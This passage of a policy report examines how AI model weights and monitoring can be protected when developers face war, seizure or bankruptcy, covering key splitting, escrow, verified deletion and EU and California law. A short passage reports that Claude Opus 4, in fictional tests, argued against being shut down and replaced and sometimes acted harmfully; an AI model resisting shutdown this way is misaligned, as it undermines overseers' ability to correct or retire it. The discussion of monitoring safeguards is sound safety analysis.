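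Most customers restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. But Amazon leaves it to customers to keep remote backups, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. A customer that had spread its data over several zones in Bahrain, which is the usual advice for surviving a fire or a power cut, could still lose everything if it had no copies elsewhere.

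### Iran's reasons and its later threats

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that Amazon declined to comment on that claim. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes it as highly unlikely that Iran knew whether US or Israeli forces used these buildings. It suggests Iran instead wanted to scare off investors in the Gulf, disrupt daily life and send a message to companies that support the US military.

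Iran then threatened the AI industry more directly. On 31 March it named 18 companies as legitimate targets, including Nvidia, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi AI firm G42. It accused them of using information and AI technology to enable "terror operations", according to The Express Tribune (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the April strike on Bahrain was retaliation for assassinations. They also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, which Dubai's government denied, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026).

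In early April the Guards released a video threatening to strike Stargate UAE if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Stargate UAE is a $30 billion AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. The video included a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts US troops. There appears to be no report of an attack on the data centre since.

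Stargate UAE is the first phase of a much larger campus. The UAE will now probably spread the later phases across the country, and it is considering building some facilities underground or inside mountains, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42, which leads the project, says work is going ahead as planned. A single strike would destroy less if the facilities were spread out, but the operators would have more buildings to guard.

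A developer's choice of customers may affect how exposed its weights are to attack. RUSI explains that the laws of war allow an army to attack a data centre that serves both civilians and a military if certain conditions are met, including that the military gain outweighs the civilian harm. A developer that serves a military from a shared building may therefore put everyone else's data there at greater risk.

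### Did the strikes harm AI models?

There are no public reports that the strikes destroyed or exposed any model's weights, or that they caused a developer's monitoring to fail. The US military runs Anthropic's Claude on AWS for some intelligence work, but Kahn notes that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected its computing. An Air Force contractor quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* said that the more sensitive government work stays in US facilities, though the strikes might have affected contractors' data.

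This is weak evidence that no model was lost. A bank that had fine-tuned a model for its own use and kept the only copy in Bahrain would have little reason to announce the loss.

The strikes disrupted services that monitoring depends on. According to AWS, the website and command-line tools that customers use to manage their machines did not work properly for much of 2 March. CloudWatch, the service that collects customers' logs and sets off alarms, was still degraded on 3 March. The third UAE zone kept running, so a model there could have gone on answering customers while the alarms meant to detect misuse or theft were unreliable.

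### Are more copies safer?

Extra copies protect weights against destruction but make capture more likely. Suppose that during a war each copy has a 10% chance of being destroyed and a separate 2% chance of being captured by the enemy. If each copy's fate is independent, the chance that all *n* copies are destroyed is 0.1ⁿ, and the chance that the enemy captures at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Copies | Chance that the war destroys all of them | Chance that the enemy captures at least one |
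|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% |

The second copy of the weights is worth making because it cuts the risk of total loss by nine percentage points and raises the risk of capture by only two. The fifth copy raises the risk of capture by almost as much but barely reduces the risk of loss.

The Gulf strikes show that copies stored close together can't be assumed to fail independently. The UAE zones were close enough for one attack to disable two of them, so two copies in the same region may be little better than one. A single distant copy would give most of the benefit if it were kept in a country unlikely to join the war, under controls as strict as the original's.

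How much a developer should fear losing a model or having an enemy capture it depends on the model. A developer that loses an ordinary commercial model has to pay to train another, which may ruin the company. If an enemy captures a model that can help people build biological weapons, the harm falls on everybody else and can't be undone. The developer will therefore tend to keep more copies of a dangerous model than the public would want.

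A developer can reasonably keep its logs in more places than its weights, because nobody can run the model from the logs. Logs still need protection, since they contain private conversations.

Weights can be captured without a battle for the data centre. After a strike, the guards may have left and the fence may be down, and looters can carry off drives without knowing what is on them. An occupying army may also have some legal basis for taking servers. The Hague Regulations of 1907 let occupiers seize privately owned equipment for transmitting news, provided that they return it and pay compensation when peace comes. If that rule covers servers, which is debatable, the occupier could return the hardware and keep a copy of the weights. The owner's main protection is to make the weights useless to whoever takes them, for instance by keeping the encryption keys in another country.

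### Moving weights in a hurry

After the strikes, the ride-hailing company Careem moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). Moving that fast can keep an app running, but it's riskier for model weights, because they can arrive before their protections are in place.

Amazon's *How do I migrate my services to another region?*, an AWS guide updated during the crisis, recommends moving the most critical data first. It covers stored files in one set of instructions and accounts, encryption keys, passwords and threat detection in another. An engineer following it under pressure could finish copying the weights before a colleague had switched on threat detection at the new site.

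Setting up the accounts and alarms first would be safer, and the copying can come last because a one-terabyte file takes only minutes to copy over a fast link. But the guide also warns that customers can't use Amazon's tools to get their data out if a region's control systems stop responding, and that networks may be congested as other customers move their data too. A developer that takes a day to prepare the new site might lose the chance to copy the file. It can avoid this choice by preparing an empty, fully monitored site in peacetime.

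Moving the weights abroad also puts them under new laws, and courts and police in the new country can issue orders about them. The guide tells customers to check whether they may legally take their data abroad, and some countries require certain data to stay within their borders. If the old site comes back online months later, it may still have a copy that nobody is monitoring.

### Ukraine's evacuation of state data

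Ukraine had to solve a similar problem in February 2022, when its rules still kept most government data off the public cloud. Parliament passed a law on cloud services on 17 February, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. In March the cabinet explicitly allowed state bodies to use data centres abroad while martial law lasted.

On the day of the invasion, Amazon staff met Ukraine's ambassador in London and listed the data that mattered most, such as the population register, land ownership and tax records. Within days Amazon was flying suitcase-sized storage devices to Poland for transport into Ukraine. Engineers there filled some with data and sent them back, and uploaded other data over the internet.

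By early June, 15 weeks into the war, Amazon had received more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data from 27 ministries, 18 universities and dozens of companies. PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes in under 45 days. Microsoft, which also took in government data, reported that Russia had aimed a cruise missile at a government data centre early in the war.

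Ten petabytes would hold 10,000 one-terabyte models, so file size wouldn't be the obstacle to evacuating a developer's weights. Ukraine's example suggests that legal permission and a list of what to save matter more, and that both should be in place before an attack.

The comparison is limited because the risk of theft matters much more for a dangerous model's weights than for a land register. A state that loses its land register can't easily prove who owns what, so keeping an extra copy in a friendly country was clearly worth the privacy risk.

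### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia planned ahead by signing an agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017 to keep copies of essential state databases there, including the population, land and business registers. The copies are kept on Estonia's own servers in a Luxembourg government data centre at Betzdorf. The arrangement is known as a *data embassy*, although it isn't a diplomatic mission and relies on its own treaty.

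Estonia decides who can access the servers. Luxembourg supplies the building, power and security, but its officials can't enter Estonia's premises without Estonian consent. The equipment and data are immune from search, requisition and seizure, so a Luxembourg court couldn't order the data centre to hand over a disk.

That immunity binds only Luxembourg, so it wouldn't stop a hacker or missiles from a country at war with Luxembourg. Since 2018, Bahrain has allowed foreign customers to keep data in its data centres under their own country's law, but this didn't protect the data from drones. Estonia's choice of a distant ally probably protects its data as much as the legal text does.

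A private developer couldn't sign such a treaty, but its government could negotiate one that covered its weights. The immunity would weaken safety oversight, because the host country's AI regulator couldn't enter the premises to inspect the model or check who is using it. A treaty for weights would therefore need to let in some outside inspector, which Estonia had no reason to want for its land register.

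### Staff and cables

War can also remove the people who do the monitoring. In October 2023, Israel called up about 300,000 reservists within days, including an estimated 10–15% of its technology workers. If only two engineers can approve access to the weights, and each has a 15% chance of being called up, the chance of losing at least one is 28%. Governments can help by exempting such staff. Ukraine, for example, has let employers it classes as critical exempt up to half of their eligible workers from mobilisation.

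Staff who are still working may be unable to reach the hardware. In the UAE, Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, and it put its employees' safety before repairs.

A team in another country is safer, but it needs a working connection to the servers. Seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Kahn reports that the war threatened both that route and the Strait of Hormuz in March. A data centre in the Gulf might keep serving local customers over local networks after losing contact with reviewers in California.

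A developer can program such a model to shut down if it loses contact for, say, 24 hours. This keeps an unsupervised model from running indefinitely, but it also lets an enemy shut down the model by cutting a cable. The disruption could be serious at Stargate UAE, whose partners say it will have enough capacity to connect every UAE government agency to advanced AI models. As a compromise, the developer could keep essential customers connected, under tighter limits, and cut off everyone else. The developer needs to agree on this with the host government beforehand, because in a crisis the host controls the building.

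### Can the US government take over a model?

Congress hasn't passed a law on seizing AI models in wartime, but several older laws might apply.

| Law | What it lets the President do | Main doubt about models |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make companies accept defence orders and fill them first | Whether it can force a developer to change a model, for instance by removing safeguards |
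| Military Selective Service Act, section 18 | Order supplies for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses | Congress had factories and goods in mind |
| Communications Act, section 706 | In war or under threat of war, take over or close communications facilities | It may cover the network but not the model |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest | It is little use against a wholly US-owned developer |

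The Defense Production Act seems the most likely to be used, as long as Congress keeps renewing it. A company that wilfully refuses a valid order risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers could face up to a year in prison. The Act also protects a company that obeys from liability for other promises it breaks as a result. So a developer that had promised its customers strict limits on the use of its model might have to break that promise, and the customers couldn't claim damages.

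In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Act to make developers of the largest models report who held the weights and how they were protected. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A President who acts without such a law has weak legal authority. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no power to seize them without authority from Congress. When the government does have authority to take property, the Constitution requires it to pay the owner, but the owner can't refuse to sell.

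In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Defense Department had threatened to use the Act to make the company remove safeguards from Claude. The department instead decided to stop using the model. But US forces were still routinely using Claude in the war against Iran, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*. Neither the developer nor the military can quickly withdraw a model that has been built into military systems.

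If the government orders priority access, the developer keeps the weights, and its staff may still be able to see how the military uses them. In a full takeover, the government controls the logs and decides who may read them. The government might well guard the weights better than the company did, since RAND expected the highest security level to need help from national security agencies. But employees without a security clearance would lose access, and they could include most of the people who know how the model misbehaves.

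## How can custody be arranged to outlast the developer?

Bankruptcy, layoffs or war can force people to improvise protection for a model's weights, as FTX's staff did for its crypto-assets. A developer can prepare by naming a *custodian*, a person or body that holds the weights, or the keys to them, and is responsible for their safety. The developer needs to do this while it is solvent, because after a bankruptcy filing it would probably need a judge's permission to hand anything over.

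### Knowing where the copies are

The cheapest preparation is an inventory that records where each copy of the weights is, who can open it and whether it is encrypted. The inventory can also record each file's *hash*, a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the file. A bankruptcy trustee who knows nothing about AI could use the hash to confirm that a file on a server is the model in the inventory. An outside law firm should also have a copy of the inventory, in case the engineers who wrote it leave.

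An inventory covers only the copies that somebody reported, and it is out of date as soon as an engineer makes another. Searching by hash finds only exact copies. If someone saves the weights at lower numerical precision, the model works almost as well, but its hash changes and the search misses it.

Keeping fewer copies makes the list more reliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a model's weights to a few known sites, such as the data centre that trained it, so that outsiders could monitor all its use. An outside party would need a way to verify that the sites were secure even against insiders.

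### Keeping the key away from the file

Encrypted weights are useless without the key, which is short enough to print on a card. A custodian can guard the key closely and leave the large encrypted file with several cloud companies. Extra copies are then much safer to keep in wartime.

The backup of the internet's root key, which lets computers check that web addresses are genuine, is stored separately from the key that decrypts it. In ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), a speaker explained that seven people share the decryption key but don't have the backup. A thief would have to steal both.

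Encryption protects weights in storage, but a server normally has to decrypt them to answer customers, so an intruder on that server may be able to copy a readable version. If the custodian loses the key, the model can't be recovered.

### Splitting a key so that no single holder matters

A key kept in one place can be lost in a single accident, but each extra copy is another that could be stolen. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) solves this by dividing a secret into *n* shares, so that any *k* of them can rebuild it but *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it.

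The method uses the fact that two points fix a straight line. Suppose the secret is 42 and any two of five holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line *y* = 42 + 5*x*. The first holder gets the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 47. The second gets 52, the third gets 57, and so on. Together, the first and third holders can see that the line rises by 10 over two steps, so they trace it back to *x* = 0 and find 42. The first holder alone knows only one point, and lines through that point can lead to any secret.

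Three points determine a parabola, so a developer that wants to require three shares uses *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², where *a* is the secret and *b* and *c* are random. In general, requiring *k* shares takes a curve of degree *k* − 1. The real scheme keeps only the remainders after dividing by a large prime number, so every possible secret is equally likely to someone with too few shares.

Each share is about as long as the secret, so splitting a one-terabyte model directly among five holders would give each of them about a terabyte to store. It is easier to encrypt the file and split the key.

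To choose *k*, suppose that each of five holders has a 20% chance of being absent in a crisis and a 5% chance of having their share stolen. If these events are independent, the chance that at least three holders are available is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or 94.2%. Replacing 0.8 with 0.05 and 0.2 with 0.95 gives the chance that a thief gets at least three shares, which is about 0.12%.

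| Shares needed | Chance that enough holders are available | Chance that a thief gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three shares instead of two lowers availability by about five percentage points and makes theft about twenty times less likely. That seems worthwhile for a dangerous model. Two shares may be enough for an ordinary model, whose loss would hurt its customers more than its theft would hurt anyone.

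Requiring every share is very secure but fragile. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members are experts in this subject, had to void its 2025 election because decrypting the result required keys from all three trustees and one had lost theirs, as Schneier reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association could hold the vote again and require only two trustees, but a developer that lost a share would have to train its model again.

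### When the holders disappear together

The figures in the table are too optimistic if all five holders work for the developer, because one round of layoffs can remove them all. If there is a 10% chance of that, on top of the ordinary absences, the chance of finding three holders falls from 94.2% to 84.8%, and giving shares to more employees cannot raise it above 90%.

Outside holders help only if there are enough of them. If two employees and three outsiders hold shares and both employees are laid off, all three outsiders must be available to supply the three shares needed, which has a 51% chance. With five outsiders, the chance that at least three are available is 94.2%. However, the two extra shares raise a thief's chance of stealing three from 0.12% to 0.38%.

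Several keys can also be compromised at once. FTX stored all the keys to some wallets in one place, and holders appointed by a single authority may all obey the same improper order. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which discusses ways for China to trace AI agents to their owners, notes that if the state appoints the holders, their independence is "institutional, not mathematical". To reduce this risk, a developer could spread key shares among a law firm, a university, an insurer and a government body, preferably in different countries.

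The root key's operators have had to solve these problems. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone from the organisations that run the root of the internet's naming system, and seeks holders from a wide range of places. The holders are volunteers who must be able to travel at short notice, and IANA keeps a pool of replacements. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires five of the seven shares to recover the backup, and each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

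Under the assumptions used for the table, at least five of the seven holders would be available only 85% of the time. IANA can accept that because, if the holders can't come, its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) tells staff to generate and publish a temporary new key. A new key won't decrypt weights encrypted with the old one, so a custodian of weights has good reason to require a smaller proportion of the shares.

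An employee who is laid off may still have a share at home, and Shamir points out that a share is gone only when even its former holder can't get at it. The developer can draw a new curve through the same secret and issue new shares, which don't combine with the old ones. But three former employees with shares from the same old set could still rebuild the key. To shut them out, the developer has to encrypt the weights under a new key and destroy every copy that the old key opens.

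Splitting a key also controls only who can open the encrypted file. Once three holders have rebuilt the key and someone has decrypted the weights, that person can copy them like any other file.

### Hardware that runs a model without releasing the file

*Confidential computing* narrows this gap. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that even the cloud company's administrators can't read. The machine has to prove that it is running approved software before it receives the key. A custodian could use such machines to keep a failed developer's service going without giving anyone the weights. Major cloud companies already offer the technology, and Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon are working with OpenAI and Anthropic to use it for models that serve customers.

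The sealed area still depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The sealed area can also hinder oversight, because investigators may be unable to look inside after an incident. By default, the hardware maker manages the keys, so the custodian has to trust another company.

Gekker and colleagues propose a *secure weight module*, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights, runs the model itself and has no command for copying the weights out. It could erase its contents if someone tried to break in. A bankruptcy trustee could sell the use of the model by selling the device, so no bidder would need the weights file.

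They think such a module is probably several years from production, and estimates for the time needed to achieve tamper resistance alone, against leading states, range from 18 months to four years. The module would also leave some problems unsolved. Somebody must hold its keys, which they describe as a policy question. A buyer could train a new model on the model's answers. A thief who stole a working module might be able to use the model without extracting the weights, unless the module also required regular permission from the custodian.

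Other proposals build the lock into the model or the chips that train it:

- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that encrypt weights during training, so that nobody could run the model outside approved sites unless an oversight body granted a key. The lock would survive the developer's collapse, but it wouldn't control what people did with the model inside those sites.
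- Some models give almost random answers without an access key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) warns that adapting them to a new use often breaks the lock, and it proposes a design meant to survive such updates. The weakness matters in a bankruptcy because many buyers would want to adapt the model.
- A developer could hand out an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, an idea in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Large models make this hard in practice. If the developer closed, every copy would stop working unless somebody had inherited its key.

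### Escrow and its release conditions

*Escrow* means that the developer leaves an asset with a neutral agent, who releases it only when agreed conditions are met. Software customers have long used this for source code, so they can maintain a program if its supplier fails. State of AI's *AI Exit Clauses and Model-Weight Escrow*, a consultant's guide for business customers, recommends quarterly deposits of models a supplier has fine-tuned for a customer. It also says suppliers rarely let the weights of proprietary models leave their platforms, so a customer of a leading developer is unlikely to get such a deal.

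A quarterly deposit can be three months old when the customer needs it. It may also be incomplete, because the customer needs software and settings to run the model, and its external filters to run it safely. An escrow agent can check that the deposit is complete only by starting the model on suitable hardware, which few agents own.

The choice of release condition is harder than it looks.

| Release condition | Advantage | Problem |
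|---|---|---|
| The developer files for bankruptcy | Public and easy to check | A court may not enforce it, and the developer may still be guarding the weights well |
| The service is down for 30 days | Easy to measure | A war or a cyberattack could cause this too |
| Nobody answers security alerts for a week | Closest to the real danger | The agent needs access to the developer's logs |
| A court or regulator orders the release | Hard to trigger by fraud | May take weeks |

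A condition that releases the weights when the developer goes bankrupt conflicts with the rule that a contract can't take property from the estate because its owner has become insolvent. An agent that already holds a copy for a licensee has a stronger legal basis for releasing it, because section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code protects the licensee's right to get it. For other releases, a condition based on what has stopped working is safer than one based on the company's finances, though the agent may still want a judge's approval.

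A mistaken release of model weights can't be undone. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on European privacy guidance, treats both publishing weights and giving them to a known partner as releases that can't be withdrawn. The recipient should therefore be vetted before a crisis, and an agreement for a dangerous model should name a qualified custodian instead of promising every customer a copy.

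Putting the key in escrow and leaving the encrypted weights with a cloud company is less risky than depositing the weights themselves, because neither the escrow agent nor the cloud company can run the model. But if nobody pays for storage and the cloud company eventually deletes the file, the key becomes useless. Common cloud prices are around $25 a month per terabyte, so storage is cheap enough to pay for years in advance.

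### Monitoring that somebody has already paid for

Monitoring costs far more than storage because it needs people. The developer in the earlier bankruptcy example spent $0.5 million a month on its security and monitoring team, so keeping that team for six months would cost $3 million. That is a quarter of the cash the developer had left on the day it filed for bankruptcy, and its lender had a claim on all of that cash. The developer would therefore have had to set the money aside before it got into financial trouble.

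Where the money is held matters as much as the amount. A reserve in the developer's own bank account becomes part of the bankruptcy estate, but creditors have a weaker claim to money the developer has paid into a trust set up to fund an independent monitor. They can still challenge a payment if the developer made it while insolvent, usually within the two years before the bankruptcy, and got too little in return.

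The monitor's contract should also give it a live feed of the logs and the power to suspend accounts and block transfers. The contract should state explicitly that these powers continue through a sale or bankruptcy, although a court might have to confirm them once the developer files for bankruptcy.

Gekker and colleagues point to US nuclear regulation as a model for continuous outside checks on AI security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at every operating reactor site full time. They work for the regulator, so a power company in financial trouble can't lay them off.

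Outside monitors have drawbacks. They know less than the developer's staff about what normal use looks like, and they can't repair a broken filter unless they have engineers. Each monitor is also one more company that criminals can attack, as the breach at Kroll showed. If the logs contain customers' conversations, the arrangement needs a legal basis for letting the monitor read them.

### Services that stop when monitoring stops

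A developer can also make the model depend on its monitoring system. Each server could require a new digital permission from that system every hour and, if none arrives, wipe the decryption key and the readable weights from its memory. If the team leaves and the monitoring system goes down, the service stops within the hour. This makes an unmonitored model safe by default, provided the key is also stored elsewhere for whoever takes over.

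Under the simplest version, a computer can go on issuing permissions long after the last person has stopped reading the alerts. A better rule would stop the service when the oldest unread alert is more than a week old. At the developer whose team of 12 received 1,000 alerts a week, cutting the team to three would stop the service after about 10 days, and cutting it to six would do so after two and a half weeks, assuming that staff read alerts in order and start with no backlog.

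Managers facing a shutdown could tell staff to mark alerts as read without reading them. Occasional test alerts would show whether anyone is reading the alerts. An administrator with enough access could also remove the check, but this would be harder if only the monitor controlled the signing key. As in a war, some customers can't safely be cut off.

None of this affects a stolen file or a licensee's copy, unless the hardware it runs on enforces the check.

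### What can verified deletion prove?

If nobody can guard a model, deleting it may be the safest option. A custodian can overwrite the file, shred the drives or destroy the encryption key while independent witnesses watch. The witnesses can check the file's hash beforehand to confirm that it is the right model, and afterwards sign a record of what they saw.

That record is good evidence that particular copies no longer exist, but it can't show that there are no others. A dishonest holder could copy the weights to a portable drive before deleting the original in front of witnesses, who would truthfully report that they had seen it destroyed. Network logs might reveal the earlier transfer, but only if they are complete and unaltered.

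Honest holders can also miss copies. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a paper on removing training data from language models, warns that erasing records from one store doesn't establish that they are gone from backups, caches, saved checkpoints or other copies. The same applies to weights, since a developer saves many checkpoints during training and a late one may be almost as capable as the finished model. If there are 20 copies and investigators have an independent 95% chance of finding each, their chance of finding them all is about 36%.

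Destroying the key avoids much of this search. Every stored copy encrypted with that key becomes useless, including forgotten ones. If rebuilding the key takes three of five shares, destroying three is enough. This works only if no one copied a share, kept the rebuilt key or saved a decrypted version of the weights.

Deletion is therefore most believable when someone has controlled every copy from the start. IANA makes copies of the root key at recorded ceremonies, seals them in numbered bags and destroys expired keys at each site. If it loses track of a copy while distributing a new key, it treats the key as compromised and never puts it into use. A developer can follow the same routine, but it can't make a lost copy useless by retiring the model, because a thief can still run it.

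### Should a failed developer's weights be kept or deleted?

Customers have the most urgent reason to want a model kept. A hospital that has built a tool on the model may need months to test a replacement, and State of AI reports legal advice to plan for 90 to 180 days. Courts may need the model as evidence of how it behaved, for instance in a lawsuit over advice it gave. Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. Some people think models might have interests that matter morally, though this is very uncertain.

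Anthropic has made the clearest promise to keep weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly and, from then on, of every model it uses significantly inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

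Anthropic's reasons for keeping the weights of retired models include benefits to users and research, and the welfare of the models, which it calls the most speculative reason. Another reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and it sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour when it had no other options. Anthropic hopes models will be less likely to act this way if retirement doesn't mean deletion.

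Preserving weights is much cheaper than keeping a model in service. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the cost of continued access grows roughly in line with the number of models. Although Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users but did not promise to do the same for every model.

The 2025 promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", so it expires just when a custodian would be needed. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, goes a little further. It says the company will "try to find a way" to preserve the weights even if it ceases to exist, though it allows an exception to preservation in extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete. Neither statement names a custodian, sets money aside or says who could open the files.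 A sale to a careless bidder would technically keep the promise, because the weights would still exist.

The argument for deleting a stored model is that it could be stolen, and the risk grows the longer it is kept. If the chance of theft is 1% each year, the chance over ten years is 9.6%. A theft usually does less harm once public models have caught up, but a model that can help people build biological weapons may stay dangerous for a long time.

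A sealed copy of the weights, encrypted and kept offline with its key split among independent holders, would serve most of the reasons for preserving a model. A court or researcher could ask the holders to unlock it, and questions about the model's welfare could still be considered later. Only customers need the model running, and only for a limited time, so a custodian could keep the service going for up to six months and then seal the weights. Every two years after that, the custodian could reconsider whether keeping them was still worth the risk.

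This plan needs a competent custodian with secure funding, and some failed developers will have neither. Their ordinary models can probably stay in encrypted storage while a court looks for a buyer. If a model's test results show that it gives real help with biological weapons, it is safer to ask the judge for permission to destroy the encryption key, and to keep the logs and test results as evidence.

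## What do current AI laws require of a developer that fails or is sold?

The European Union, California and New York have passed AI laws that require the largest developers to protect their weights in some way. None of these laws requires a failing developer to transfer its weights to a competent holder or delete them, and a developer that names a custodian or pays for monitoring in advance does so voluntarily. The three laws also may not cover a company that buys only the weights.

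The relevant questions are whether each law requires developers to secure model weights, whether that duty lasts through insolvency, whether it binds a buyer, and whether the developer must tell anyone about the insolvency or sale.

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name.

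The Act doesn't define "adequate". Developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help demonstrate compliance. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its safety and security chapter. A company that signs must specify which attackers its security should stop, including insiders, and maintain that protection until it has published the weights for download or securely deleted them.

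The commitment protects weights for longer than any other rule in this section. It continues after the developer retires the model, and it has no exception for insolvency. However, it exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download, so it would probably not have covered Character.AI's adapted versions of open models.

The code also requires managers to oversee the allocation of enough people, money and computing power to those responsible for managing risk. A signatory that dismissed its whole security team would find it hard to show that it was still following the code.

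The rules on telling the authorities are looser. A signatory must reassess its safety framework if its security is likely to become much less effective. It must also update its report on the model if its case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds. The update is due within "a reasonable amount of time", which a company in chaos could stretch to months. The company must then send the update to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it.

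Developers must also send the AI Office a new report on their most capable models every six months, unless the models' abilities and behaviour haven't changed. A failing company could therefore skip the report while its security collapses, because its model may well stay the same.

A signatory must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for acceptable risk would fail. The code doesn't require the list to include the loss of its security team or its funding, but if a signatory included them, either event would be a clear reason to update the report.

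According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act's duties stay with the provider after a share purchase. If a company buys only the weights and offers the model in Europe, regulators would probably treat it as a provider, although the definition doesn't clearly cover a company that bought a finished model. If it only stores the weights, it hasn't put anything on the market, so Article 55 probably doesn't apply. The code binds the buyer only if it signs.

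### The EU's bankruptcy clause

The AI Act's rule for bankrupt providers, in Article 18, covers documentation. Providers of *high-risk AI systems*, such as software that screens job applicants, must keep their technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Each EU country must decide how those documents will stay available if a provider based there goes bankrupt or closes before then.

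Article 18 applies to high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, so it could cover a hiring tool built on a large model without covering the model itself. Signatories to the code for general-purpose models promise to store their documentation securely for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Because the company itself makes that promise, it offers little protection once the company has closed.

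Even where Article 18 applies, it preserves a description of the system, not the weights. That description could still help a trustee or regulator work out what a failed company built. The article also shows that EU legislators foresaw that providers could go bankrupt, but made arrangements only for keeping their files.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers *frontier models*, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The AGORA archive of AI laws reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The main duties apply to *large frontier developers*, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

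A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard, so a developer can comply by following a weak plan.

If the developer weakens its plan, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. So it seems able to dismiss its security team, rewrite the plan the same day and leave the old version published for a month. During that time, the law still forbids it from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

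California's SB 53 counts unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, as a *critical safety incident* only if it "results in death or bodily injury", which excludes most thefts. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition, so SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the state about the theft of a dangerous model's weights if the thief hasn't yet hurt anyone.

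Staff may be the state's best source of information about a developer in trouble. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger, and it bars contracts that would stop them. A developer can't use a severance agreement to keep its security engineers from reporting such a danger. For these employees, the definition of an incident is slightly wider than elsewhere in the law and includes weight thefts that result in property damage.

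California's law doesn't mention insolvency. A bankrupt developer still has to follow valid state law, so it must comply with its own framework for as long as it meets the law's definition of a covered developer. California could cite that duty to oppose a trustee who tried to abandon the weights, though a duty to follow one's own plan is a weaker basis for an objection than a rule on storing hazardous waste.

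Under SB 53, the fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The maximum fine equals the cost of the security team in the earlier bankruptcy example for two months. In a bankruptcy, creditors would bear most of the fine. The law's enforcement section provides for fines but not for orders to secure or delete weights.

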